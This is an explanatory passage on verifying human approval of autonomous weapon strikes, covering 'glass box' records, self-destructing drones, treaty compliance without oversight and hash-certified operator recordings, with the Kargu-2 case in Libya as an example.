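The scheme is harder to apply to a drone that explodes on its target, because the explosion destroys the glass box. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, but jamming could block the message. A state could also keep undeclared drones without glass boxes, and inspectors would then need wreckage or witnesses to link an attack to that state. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to study cheating systematically and work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves.

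The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. These examples are only partly reassuring for a human approval requirement, because a state gains little from using such weapons secretly. Removing human approval could give a state a real advantage in a fast fight, so its rivals would have more reason to suspect it of doing so.

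A state could keep verifiable records of operators' approvals without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes of the recordings and later confirm that a recording is genuine. Such a record might have settled the argument over whether a Kargu-2 drone attacked by itself in Libya. The force that flew it could have produced the recording of the operator's approval, and the intermediary could have confirmed that the recording was made before the accusation.
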